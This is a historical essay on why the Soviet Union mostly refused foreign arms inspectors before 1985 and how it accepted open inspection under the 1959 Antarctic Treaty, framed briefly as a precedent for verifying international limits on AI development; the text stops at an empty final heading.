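# When the Soviet Union Accepted Arms Inspection before Gorbachev, and What It Suggests for AI

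## Why Moscow usually refused foreign inspectors

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to let in foreign inspectors to check whether it was keeping agreements about its weapons. From 1946, when the United Nations first debated the control of atomic weapons, until March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, many proposals failed at least partly because of this refusal. But Soviet governments did agree to open inspection in Antarctica, limited visits to bases on the Moon and structures on the seabed, international checks on other countries' nuclear reactors, and American observers at some nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. An agreement to limit the development of powerful artificial intelligence could face the same difficulty, since rival states would want to know what was happening inside each other's computing centres but might not want to show their own.

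An on-site inspection is a visit to a site by foreign or international personnel to check that a state is keeping an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* separates routine visits, which follow a schedule or quota, from challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another of a breach. Some treaties call the inspector an observer. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other remote sensors, which it uses to monitor others without entering their territory. Reciprocity means that a state grants access only to states that grant it the same access.

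### Control first or disarmament first

The argument began in June 1946 in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant and would license and inspect the rest. No great power would be able to use its veto to protect a violator. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he said that one of the authority's first tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and penalties for cheating were in place.

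Baruch argued that governments had tried simple renunciation before and it had failed. A country asked to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". An unchecked ban would leave the states that complied exposed to any that did not, and they might have little warning. He thought that once several countries had nuclear plants, a state that seized one could have a bomb within twelve months.

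Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months, and afterwards adopt measures to ensure compliance, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). In July he told a committee of the Commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. By the following February he was complaining that eight months had been lost. He argued in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that the ban should not wait for a full control system, which would take time to design even if the talks went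 smoothly. States had outlawed poison gas and germ warfare by treaty, he said. In his view, the American plan aimed to give one country a monopoly of atomic energy.

Each side's plan would have exposed the other side first. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would have surveyed Soviet uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed the world's only atomic arsenal relying only on a signed agreement. It is hard to say how much either government hoped for agreement. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that a deal was possible or even desirable. But the Soviet argument was more than a tactic for 1946, because Soviet diplomats were still making it long after Stalin's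 death.

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Geneva to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Jacobson and Stein recount in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the delegates spent three weeks on the agenda alone. The Soviet side wanted to begin with an agreement to stop testing, and the American side with the control system. The Soviet draft treaty would have banned tests from the day of signature, but it committed the parties to little more on control than setting up some machinery and a number of monitoring posts still to be agreed. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, thought it pointless to design controls before anyone had decided what to control. The delegates eventually gave up on an agenda and discussed both subjects together.

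Tsarapkin also supplied the best-known statement of the Soviet view, which *The politics of verification*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes at length. He complained that the negotiators were like people arguing over whether to keep a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear was still in the woods. They would fall out over the brand of mothballs, and the bear would survive. SIPRI gives the reply an American might have made, that if the skin can't be preserved, the hunters will have wasted their time shooting the bear. It also finds some merit in Tsarapkin's position, since two parties who already hold a valuable skin have every reason to look after it, whereas a search for the perfect preservative may never end. That assumes both hunters want the skin, but in disarmament each might prefer that the other shoot his bear while he quietly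 keeps his own.

The two governments argued the point more precisely in 1961, just after issuing a joint statement of principles for disarmament. John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser, insisted that inspectors must check the forces a state kept as well as those it gave up. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, answered that Moscow favoured strict control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments".

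Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and agrees to scrap 300. Under Zorin's rule, inspectors only watch the 300 being cut up. Under McCloy's, they also count the other 700 and look for any the state never declared. Watching the 300 being destroyed proves little about how many remain, because the state might really have started with 1,500. But in checking the remaining missiles, the inspectors also learn where they are.

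### What an inspector could learn

Soviet officials said that control without disarmament was espionage, and they had a point. As SIPRI observes, the data that show whether a state is complying can also help an enemy aim at it. The clearest case is President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955, under which each country would have let the other's aircraft photograph its whole territory and the two would have exchanged blueprints of their military establishments. American leaders feared a surprise attack, and the flights might have calmed them. But the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and chiefly lacked good information about where the targets were. Openness could therefore expose the Soviet Union, as the weaker side, to a danger that the United States did not face.

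Jacob Malik, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, argued in 1948 that it would be folly to disclose everything, because the other side could find a pretext for dropping disarmament once it knew all it wanted to know. In a story the Arms Control Association retells, the American envoy Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, that inspectors would look only for forbidden tests. Khrushchev compared him to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. In July 1963 Khrushchev said publicly that the Soviet government would not open its doors to "NATO intelligence agents".

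Even reciprocal inspections would have favored the United States, because the Soviet Union had more left to hide. Shearer (1984), in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, notes that Soviet analysts could read congressional hearings, Defense Department reports, public speeches and trade journals such as *Aviation Week*. He thought it nearly impossible for Washington to plan, pay for and deploy a forbidden weapon in secret. Moscow would therefore have given up secrets in return for a good deal of information it already had. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, Soviet delegates gave roughly this reason for refusing to discuss controls on missiles and aircraft, saying that the West would gain secret information and the Soviet Union nothing comparable. Shearer, an American colonel who was arguing for more inspection, found the Soviet lack of interest "entirely understandable".

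Soviet officials habitually kept secrets from one another too. In the early rounds of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969, the Soviet diplomats knew little about their country's weapons, and their military colleagues were reluctant to tell them more. Years later, when the delegation handed over official figures for Soviet bombers and missile launchers, its head, Vladimir Semyonov, remarked that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history".

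American requests for inspection were not necessarily all sincere. SIPRI cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at the first SALT talks. President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and Smith thought Nixon must have known that the demand had little chance of being accepted. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. As long as Washington could rely on Moscow to refuse, it could ask for access without thinking hard about granting similar access in return. The number of Soviet refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much inspection the United States would have accepted at home.

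### Agreements that needed no visitors

One way around the deadlock was to ban only what outsiders could detect from a distance. The test-ban treaty of August 1963 covered explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not the underground tests that had kept the two sides arguing about inspectors.

Satellites widened the range of such agreements because they could check compliance without sending inspectors into the country, where they might see more than the agreement covered. During the 1960s President Johnson told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the United States was ready to place "maximum reliance" on national technical means, at least for some kinds of limit. The Arms Control Association thinks this was probably a key factor in the Soviet decision to begin the SALT negotiations. The first SALT agreements, signed in 1972, did not provide for on-site inspection.

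What the SALT agreements limited depended largely on what satellites could see. A satellite could not see how many warheads were inside a missile, but it could see the silo, submarine or bomber, so the negotiators limited those. As Shearer explains, both sides could therefore stay within the limits and still add warheads. The American Minuteman III missile carried three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon nine or ten. The second SALT treaty, which the two governments signed in 1979 and the US Senate never ratified, was meant to close this gap by capping each type of missile at the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it. That rule allowed the Soviet SS-18 ten, although it could lift many more. The agreements did not cover missile production or spare missiles for reloading a launcher.

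Sometimes the two governments did without serious checking. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons required its members only to consult and co-operate if problems arose. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended this, arguing that the weapons were of doubtful use and would not alter the military balance. A Soviet commentary also described limited verification as sufficient. By the mid-1980s Washington had changed its view, and Vice-President George Bush was blaming the lack of effective verification for persistent allegations of cheating.

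### What counts as accepting inspection

Lists of early treaties with inspection clauses can make Soviet policy look more open than it was. The Arms Control Association names several, starting with the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, but adds that none of them affected vital interests or covered the most important weapons. The Soviet Union also accepted more inspection under some of these treaties than under others.

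A government can offer inspection without admitting anyone. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year under a full test ban, but Khrushchev withdrew the offer in 1963 before any took place. A government risks little by making an offer the other side is sure to reject, and the Soviet and American governments both made some offers of this kind so that they could blame each other for the failure. Signing a treaty is a stronger commitment because it fixes the terms in writing, but it may still bring no visitors. In 1976 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that provided for American observers at certain peaceful nuclear explosions, which were for engineering purposes such as digging a canal. The United States had still not ratified it in the mid-1980s, so the observers had no right to come. Once a treaty is in force the right exists, but it may go unused. There is evidence of how a host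 behaves towards inspectors only after they have arrived.

Where an inspection happens matters as much as the stage at which it happens. Antarctica, the Moon and the bed of the open ocean are nobody's territory, and inspectors there see what a state has chosen to bring. An inspection in an allied country may reveal something about the alliance, but the ally bears most of the intrusion. Inspectors on Soviet soil have to cross the border and travel through the country, which is what Malik and Khrushchev were describing. Soviet agreement to let inspectors enter a hut in Antarctica is therefore weak evidence that Moscow would let them enter a missile base, even though both are on-site inspection.

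Under Khrushchev and Brezhnev, Moscow usually refused inspection, and each agreement to allow it was an exception. The early 1980s were a bad time for arms control, and Nazarkin (2021) recalls that all the American-Soviet negotiations had ended or stopped. Soviet acceptance of inspection after March 1985 needs a different explanation, because Gorbachev changed the policy itself. In January 1986 he declared that verification was no problem as far as his government was concerned, and in April 1987 he called for inspectors at missile bases, test ranges and factories. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that he signed that December led to 851 inspections over thirteen years. Soviet negotiators were soon proposing kinds of access that the United States could not accept.

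## How the Soviet Union came to accept open inspection in Antarctica

On 1 December 1959, the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which gave American observers the right to enter any Soviet station in Antarctica at any time. Soviet diplomats in Geneva were still resisting foreign inspectors in the nuclear test ban talks, then in their second year. Twelve governments signed the treaty: the two superpowers, Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Chile, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa. It reserves the area south of 60 degrees south, including the ice shelves, for peaceful purposes. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although soldiers and military equipment may support research and other peaceful work.

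### What Article VII allows

Most of the inspection rules are in Article VII, printed in full in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Paragraph 1 lets each of the twelve governments name observers. A country that joins later can do so only while it is doing substantial research in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. Observers must be nationals of the country that names them. Their government must give their names to the other countries with inspection rights, but the article gives those countries no power to reject anyone. The inspectors therefore work for rival governments rather than an international body.

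Paragraph 2 gives each observer "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas". Paragraph 3 opens all stations, installations and equipment to inspection, along with ships and aircraft where they load or unload cargo or people. An observer could board a Soviet supply ship unloading at the edge of the ice, but the treaty gave him no right to stop it on the open sea.

Paragraph 4 also allows any government that can name observers to observe any part of Antarctica from the air at any time. Only four years earlier, Moscow had rejected the Open Skies plan, which would have allowed such flights over Soviet territory.

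Observers don't need to suspect a breach, stay within a quota or announce a visit, so the usual distinction between routine and challenge inspections hardly applies. Article VII also has no rules on equipment and doesn't mention photographs or samples.

Paragraph 5 requires each country to tell the others in advance about three things:

- expeditions to or within Antarctica by its ships or nationals, and any expedition that it hosts or that sets out from its territory
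- the stations its nationals occupy
- any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring in for peaceful work

Observers can check these notices against what they find. Failing to declare a hut would be a breach even if it contained only weather instruments. The legal scholar Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, expected the paperwork to "keep many hands busy" in foreign offices and navy departments. He pointed out that a country must report any expedition leaving its territory, even one it has no part in, so New Zealand would have to announce American expeditions that sailed from Christchurch.

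Article VIII puts observers under the jurisdiction of their own country alone, so neither the host station nor a government claiming the land can arrest them. Their reports go to all the countries with inspection rights. Article IX lets governments use their rights from the day the treaty comes into force, even if they have not agreed on detailed procedures.

But the treaty has no strong means of enforcement. If two governments disagree about what an observer has found, they must consult, and the dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if all the parties to it consent. Hayton reports that the United States and Britain were among those wanting some compulsory jurisdiction, and that the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries refused. An American observer could therefore report a Soviet breach, but no court could rule on it without Moscow's agreement. Under the Baruch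 plan, no government could have vetoed the penalties for a breach.

### How Moscow got a seat at the table

The first American plans for Antarctica left the Soviet Union out. In 1948 the United States proposed to make its own territorial claim and share sovereignty with the seven countries that already had claims (Reynolds 1963, *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*). Two years later Moscow sent notes to the United States and six other governments, refusing to recognise any claims, reserving its own rights and insisting on taking part in any settlement. It based its case on the Russian explorer Bellingshausen, who it said had discovered the continent in 1820.

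Historical arguments mattered less once Soviet scientists were living in Antarctica. The International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and involved scientists from about 67 countries, gave Moscow a reason to build stations there. By February 1958 the Soviet Union had five stations and was setting up a sixth, and only the United States was doing more in Antarctica. All the Soviet stations were in the sector claimed by Australia. Australia hastily issued an invitation after the Soviet Union announced its plans, but Moscow ignored the invitation.

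Some American officials still hoped to keep the Soviet Union out of any settlement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want it in a group that would administer Antarctica, and they feared it would turn the American proposal to its own advantage. When the National Security Council discussed the matter in 1958, Eisenhower reminded the navy's chief, Admiral Arleigh Burke, that the United States could not remove the Soviets if they decided to stay. On 2 May that year, the United States invited the Soviet Union and ten other countries to negotiate a treaty.

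By the time the conference opened in October 1959, the Americans considered Soviet participation essential. *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, which accompanied the U.S. delegation's instructions, advised against signing unless the Soviet Union and all seven claimants signed too. A treaty without the Soviet Union would have left the second-largest presence on the continent uninspected.

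### Putting the territorial claims aside

The territorial claims complicated inspection because they made it unclear who could let an inspector in. Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway each claimed part of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. In the 1952–53 season, according to Reynolds, Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that had come ashore. The British later tore down an Argentine hut and a Chilean one on Deception Island. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but both reserved the right to make them later.

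Without an agreement about sovereignty, Australia could have cited a visit by its observers to Mirny, a Soviet station in the sector Australia claimed, as evidence that it governed the area. Moscow would have had good reason to refuse such a visit. If Soviet observers had asked to visit an Australian station, the request itself might have looked like recognition of Australia's claim.

Article IV avoids the problem by leaving ownership undecided. Countries that sign the treaty do not give up their claims or the basis for future ones, and they do not have to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing anyone does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. The US National Academies describe this as an agreement to disagree. Under Article IV, an inspection could not count as an act of government, and a country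 that admitted observers to its station conceded nothing about the land under it.

By March 1959, talks among the twelve governments had reached a serious impasse over the draft article. That month Richard Casey, the Australian minister for external affairs, met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Nikolai Firubin, at Broadbeach in Queensland. Hall, in *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations*, credits Casey with convincing Firubin of the article's merits and so breaking the deadlock.

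France then objected from the other side, proposing on the second day of the Washington conference to drop the clause that protected countries which did not recognise existing claims. In *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation to the Conference*, Phleger (1959) reported telling the French that any treaty had to include it. The clause, which protected the Soviet position as much as the American one, stayed in the treaty.

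The freeze on territorial claims made it easier for the claimants to let foreigners inspect land they considered their own. Moscow had no territory in Antarctica to protect, but it needed assurance that joining the system would not mean accepting Australia's authority over the land where Soviet stations stood.

### Agreement on the inspectors

The United States would not sign a treaty without inspection. Its position paper listed an "effective right of inspection" of all activities in Antarctica among the provisions the treaty had to contain, along with peaceful use and the freeze on claims. The American delegation had given the other governments draft articles in November 1958, including one on observers.

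The early signs from Moscow were mixed. The two countries had exchanged observers during the Geophysical Year, but in January 1959 The Press' *Observers in Antarctic* (1959) reported that the Soviet Union had declined an invitation to continue the exchange, after first indicating that it might accept. The newspaper could give no reason. The observers would have been scientists following each other's research rather than weapons inspectors, so the refusal is only indirect evidence of Moscow's view of the treaty.

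By spring the Soviet position was clearer. On 28 April Paul Daniels, the American diplomat in charge of Antarctic affairs, met Yuri Filippov, a first secretary at the Soviet embassy. They agreed that both sides might accept having no limit on the number of observers. The understanding was tentative, but it would remove the kind of restriction that caused trouble in the test-ban talks, where the two sides would spend years arguing over how many inspections to allow.

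Two weeks later the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch and went through the draft treaty with him. Menshikov said he did not at that time foresee any major difficulties with the article on observers, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). Daniels also suggested that military personnel might be useful for inspections, and noted no sign of disagreement.

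Daniels wrote this account himself and had an interest in showing that the talks were going well, but later events support it. He met Soviet diplomats again on 12 and 14 May and concluded that the two governments now disagreed only about which countries could join the treaty later and how to settle disputes. He no longer listed inspection as a disagreement, five months before the conference began.

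Moscow got part of what it wanted on membership. It had tried to bring more countries into the conference, and its ally Poland had asked to attend. Washington wanted to exclude Communist governments that it did not recognise. The final text let any member of the United Nations join, while other countries needed the consent of all the governments with a seat at the treaty's regular meetings. Poland joined in June 1961, but it had no right to send observers unless it had a substantial research programme.

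### The ban on nuclear explosions

The treaty's ban on nuclear explosions was harder to agree on than its inspection rules. Gaston (1996), in *New Zealand and the Antarctic Treaty 1945 to 1961*, identifies the ban as one of the two most disruptive issues at the conference, along with whether countries not active in Antarctica could join. Article I already prohibited weapons tests, so the argument was about explosions for engineering or science.

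The United States was the party reluctant to rule out nuclear explosions in Antarctica. It had started a programme called Plowshare in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. In early November, Australia and Argentina proposed a compromise that would have allowed non-military explosions and the dumping of nuclear waste if a government first notified and consulted the others.

The Soviet delegation wanted to delete the conditions and ban such explosions altogether. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, Phleger told the Secretary of State that the Soviets argued the exception would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. The second point was reasonable, because under a complete ban any nuclear explosive an observer found at a station would be a breach. If the treaty allowed some explosions, the observer would have to work out what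 the device was for, and one meant to blast out a harbour could also provide data for a weapon. Soviet diplomats in Geneva were treating inspection as an obstacle to a ban, but at the Antarctic conference they argued for a broader ban partly because it would make inspection easier.

They did not insist on it, and said they could also accept a treaty with no article on the subject. Several southern countries seem to have cared at least as much. Chile wanted to prohibit all nuclear tests. Argentina also preferred a total ban, although it had co-sponsored the compromise. New Zealand's first choice was a complete ban, its second was to allow explosions only with unanimous consent, and its third was the Australian-Argentine text.

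The final Article V bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica and the disposal of radioactive waste there. Under the article, this rule could change only if all the countries entitled to attend the treaty's regular meetings joined a wider international agreement on nuclear explosions or waste, whose rules would then apply in Antarctica too. The United States thus kept civilian explosions possible in principle, but could not carry them out unless the Soviet Union joined the wider agreement.

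### What the Soviet Union wanted

The fullest American assessment of Soviet aims is the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), which dates from February of that year, before the formal invitation. Analysts from several intelligence agencies concluded that science was a major Soviet interest. Antarctic weather data might improve long-range forecasts, which mattered for farming on marginal land and for shipping along the Arctic coast. Soviet scientists also wanted observation posts in the southern hemisphere for studying the upper atmosphere and tracking satellites. The Soviet Union had been whaling in Antarctic waters since 1946, but the analysts did not expect economic interests to affect its decisions much.

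They had no evidence of current Soviet military interest beyond the possible military value of the scientific data. They considered missile testing and bases for submarines or aircraft possible but unlikely. They expected the Soviet Union to demand unhampered access and accept nothing less than equal status, and thought it would probably insist on unanimous decisions. The treaty as signed does require every government with a seat at the meetings to approve new measures, so the Soviet Union could block any it disliked.

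The estimate also suggested that Soviet leaders might compromise in Antarctica to look reasonable, because being difficult there could harm more important negotiations. That is plausible, since they were asking the West to trust them on a test ban at the time. But the American analysts were guessing at motives, and they were not considering how Moscow would respond to foreign inspectors in particular. They did foresee difficulties over what a demilitarised Antarctica would mean, but although Menshikov had questions about the clause on military personnel, he did not make it an obstacle.

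Soviet sources give better evidence for some of these motives. *Red Antarctic* (Gan 2009) uses Russian and Australian archives to trace Soviet interest in the continent from 1946 to 1958. Gan finds that the American attempt to exclude the Soviet Union made it more determined to get a foothold, and that once its people had arrived, they did not intend to leave. This fits the CIA's view that access and equal standing mattered to Moscow.

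The archives also show disagreements that the American analysts missed. As the Geophysical Year was ending, the Soviet government tried to cut back its Antarctic research, according to *Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year* (2009). The CIA had expected Soviet activity to continue after 1958 and possibly grow. The article contrasts the political outlook of Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, with that of Mikhail Somov, deputy director of the Arctic and Antarctic Research Institute. Somov managed to soften the effect of the government's plans. Both politicians and scientists cared about national prestige, which may help explain why the programme continued. In *Will the Russians abandon Mirny to the penguins after 1959*, Gan also describes the Soviet attitude to international scientific projects in Antarctica as consistently positive.

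Science explains why the Soviet Union was in Antarctica and wanted to stay, but not why a government so protective of its secrets let foreign officials search its stations. According to Bulkeley (2009), in *The political origins of the Antarctic Treaty*, the treaty system has a "creation myth" in which scientific co-operation produced the treaty and inspection simply came with it. Bulkeley thinks the myth contains an important truth along with a good deal of misinformation.

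The evidence for why the Soviet Union accepted inspection in Antarctica is circumstantial. Gan's archival study ends in 1958, before Filippov and Daniels discussed the number of observers, and Menshikov did not explain over lunch why he was unconcerned. The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union had little to hide there. If the CIA was right about the stations, an American observer would find scientists, instruments and fuel. The main danger of inspection at home was that it would reveal where Soviet missiles were, and an observer in Antarctica could not learn that. The treaty also banned weapons from the continent, so the old dispute about whether inspectors could look at the forces a country kept did not arise.

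Moscow may also have seen some advantage in inspection. The US Navy ran the supply operation for the American stations, and Menshikov had paid attention to the clause that allowed military personnel to work in Antarctica. Under Article VII, Soviet observers could visit those stations and see what the navy was doing. The Americans had similar worries about Soviet intentions, though a policy paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* judged that Antarctica's strategic significance appeared "remote". Neither government had much military reason to cheat, and each could gain some reassurance by inspecting the other's stations.

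In return, the Soviet Union gave up the right to use Antarctica for military purposes and, while the treaty lasted, to make a territorial claim. As Hayton noted, the original signatories had no way to leave the treaty for the first thirty years. Moscow therefore could not withdraw its consent to inspection if relations with Washington got worse, as they soon did. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty on 2 November 1960, and it came into force the following June. American observers visited Soviet stations in January 1964, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

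## What inspectors did at Soviet Antarctic stations

The United States had insisted on a right of inspection, but it did not use that right in the first two Antarctic summers after the treaty came into force in June 1961.

### Whether to inspect at all

Officials in Washington had not decided whether to carry out inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the State Department's published papers from the Kennedy years lists three documents on that question, and others on using scientific missions for inspection, what inspectors should look at and who should run the programme. Putting the inspection system into practice became the State Department's chief concern in Antarctica, according to the office's *Volume Summary*.

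The Defense Department wanted to confirm that other countries, particularly the Soviet Union, were doing nothing military in Antarctica. But it also had to protect classified material on its own ships, some of which would be carrying foreign inspectors. The other governments could already inspect American stations, and they were more likely to do so once Washington had set an example.

In October 1961, the U.S. Navy asked what a crew should do if a foreign observer came aboard and found classified papers. It had already limited the code equipment on ships open to inspection so that any damage from an observer seeing it could be repaired. But the USS *Arneb* was still carrying other papers of every classification, and would continue to do so unless ordered otherwise.

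Owen, the State Department's special assistant for Antarctica, drafted an answer. *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs* proposed letting observers examine papers only enough to confirm that they were papers. American personnel would stop them from reading anything marked "Secret" or "Confidential", and ships and stations would keep as few such documents as possible. Owen asked the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency for its views, calling the question one of the first cases of "inspection law".

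Under this rule, an observer could open a locker to check that it held documents rather than equipment, but could not read them. The United States could hardly have claimed a broader right for its own observers, so the rule would have protected Soviet files too. It did little to hinder a search for missiles or a military base, which are too large to hide among papers. It mattered more for scientific instruments, because the papers might be the best evidence of what an instrument was for. American officers had faced, on a small scale, the problem behind the Soviet objection to inspection on Soviet territory, which was that a visitor might learn more than the agreement required.

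Soviet diplomats said little about inspection. At the treaty meeting in Buenos Aires in July 1962, the American delegation noted that the Soviets had so far avoided mentioning it. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty*, one Soviet delegate did remark that the exchange of advance information was a "political" subject connected with the inspection system. The Soviet ambassador made a point of telling the Americans that the treaty should be an "example" to other agreements. He may have been thinking of its general spirit rather than Article VII, since his government was still resisting inspectors almost everywhere else.

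The index also records consultations between the two governments about inspection, involving Paul Daniels, who had discussed the draft treaty with the Soviet ambassador in 1959. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1966) cites State Department press releases of 13 September and 18 November 1963. The first announced that the United States would inspect, so even without the consultations Moscow had four months' warning before any American observer reached a Soviet station.

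### Vostok and Mirny in January 1964

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1963) described the jobs of the nine observers the United States appointed. Four were diplomats, including John Guthrie, who ran the State Department's office for the Soviet Union. The others were George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; Charles Bates, a Defense Department geophysicist; Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and two Interior Department biologists, John Buckley and Victor Scheffer. The biologists were useful because the treaty governments were working on a convention to protect Antarctic wildlife.

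In December a State Department official, Reynolds, gave a talk on Antarctic policy, apparently to these observers. He advised them not to mention the quarrels over huts on Deception Island to the countries involved, even as a joke. He was asking them to reassure governments more than to catch violators, and he told them that their work would help "to dispel any possible suspicion" of breaches.

Seven of the nine travelled in January, in two groups. Guthrie, Ruina, Scheffer and the interpreter Michel Ivy visited the French, New Zealand and Soviet stations, and the other three visited the Argentine, Chilean and British stations.

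On Sunday 12 January, Guthrie's group flew 706 miles from McMurdo, the main American station, to Vostok. The Press' *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny* (1964) reported that they were on the first of three flights taking US Navy construction workers and equipment to the Soviet station. The workers were going to put up a 130-foot antenna for a joint study of cosmic rays. The observers spent the night at Vostok and left with the last flight.

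The flight to Mirny, the main Soviet station, was delayed by at least a day. By 18 January the group was back at McMurdo and had also visited New Zealand's Scott Base and, briefly, the American station at the South Pole, according to The Press' *Antarctic Inspectors* (1964). The two inspections of Soviet stations had taken less than a week, including travel.

Observers had to look for breaches of the treaty's rules, but the treaty included no checklist. Papers Past's *N.Z. May Appoint Polar Base Inspector* shows that New Zealand officials, who were considering their own inspector that November, expected him to look for defence installations, including nuclear weapon sites.

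The inspectors probably saw mostly scientific equipment at the Soviet stations. *Russians in the Antarctic*, which describes the Soviet expedition's work in 1966, mentions studies at Vostok of the upper atmosphere, cosmic rays, the earth's magnetic field and sources of radio waves. The expedition also supplied weather information to Soviet whaling fleets. Some of this work used antennas and receivers that could have had military uses, so an electrical engineer like Ruina was a sensible choice of inspector.

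The Soviet staff were already used to American visitors. Shortly before the inspection, Rear-Admiral Reedy, who commanded the US Navy's Antarctic support force, and the head of the American research programme had spent three hours at Mirny. Papers Past's *American Antarctic Leaders Visit Russian Base* shows them with Mikhail Somov, the leader of the Soviet expedition. Reedy came as a guest, but the Soviet stations also admitted the inspectors, who had a right to enter under Article VII.

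The observers submitted their report in May 1964, and it went to Congress that September. It covered the stations of six countries in eight printed pages. Two years later, American officials said inspections had found no irregularities "and none were expected", according to The Press' *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (1966).

New Zealand, Australia and Britain all inspected American stations in 1963, before the United States inspected anyone else's. New Zealand must have done so in the last weeks of the year, since in late November it was still deciding whether to appoint observers. The inspectors had something to check, because the United States was running a nuclear power plant at McMurdo and could not leave its radioactive waste on the continent. All three countries were American allies, so their visits were only a mild test of how Washington would treat inspectors. Still, the United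 States had opened its own stations to inspection before its observers arrived at Vostok.

### Later visits

Americans inspected Soviet stations again during the 1966–67 season, on a tour of seven countries' stations, according to the State Department's *Report of United States observers on inspection of Antarctic stations* (1967). That season's new list of observers included a specialist in missile and rocket design. In 1971 an American team returned to Mirny and also inspected French and Australian stations and a Danish cargo ship. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the State Department produced a 96-page *Report of the 1971 Antarctic inspection* (1971).

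*Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica*, by Scully, who led the 1980 inspection, is the best account of how a visit worked. His team of five included two people from the State Department's partner agency for arms control and two from the Navy. They sailed along the Antarctic Peninsula in an American icebreaker and flew to each station in its helicopters. They inspected six stations between 27 January and 1 February. On 31 January they inspected both the Polish station, Arctowski, and the Soviet one, Bellingshausen, so neither inspection can have taken a full day.

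Scully called the visits "official, yet friendly" and said that every station had received the team warmly. The inspectors found no violations. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan about five weeks earlier, and relations between the American and Soviet governments were very bad, but the Soviet station still admitted two American naval officers and two arms control officials.

Scully counted five earlier American inspections, at least three of which included Soviet stations. Inspectors visited Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, in 1983. Inspectors therefore visited Soviet stations in at least five seasons before Gorbachev came to power, about once every four or five years.

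The Soviet Union seems not to have carried out inspections of its own in these years. The Press's list of inspections from 1963 to 1966 includes two by Argentina but none by Moscow. The evidence for the following years is thinner, but it shows no Soviet inspection before 1985 either. Moscow did not need inspections to see American stations, because the exchanges that had lapsed in 1959 later resumed. Reynolds, for example, mentions a Soviet scientist who was at the American Byrd Station.

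Russia eventually carried out inspections with the United States. The State Department (2012) announced a joint inspection tour for that January, the first joint tour by either country. Liston, one of the four Americans on it, recalls in *A Navy Guy on "the Ice"* that he was the team's designated arms control inspector and the only American member with military experience. By then, inspectors were also checking compliance with the treaty's environmental rules.

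Governments have carried out 386 inspections since 1962, and 23 of the 29 countries with inspection rights have taken part. The total probably counts each site separately. Australia, one of the first countries to inspect, had sent teams on only 12 occasions since 1963, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*.

### What the visits could show

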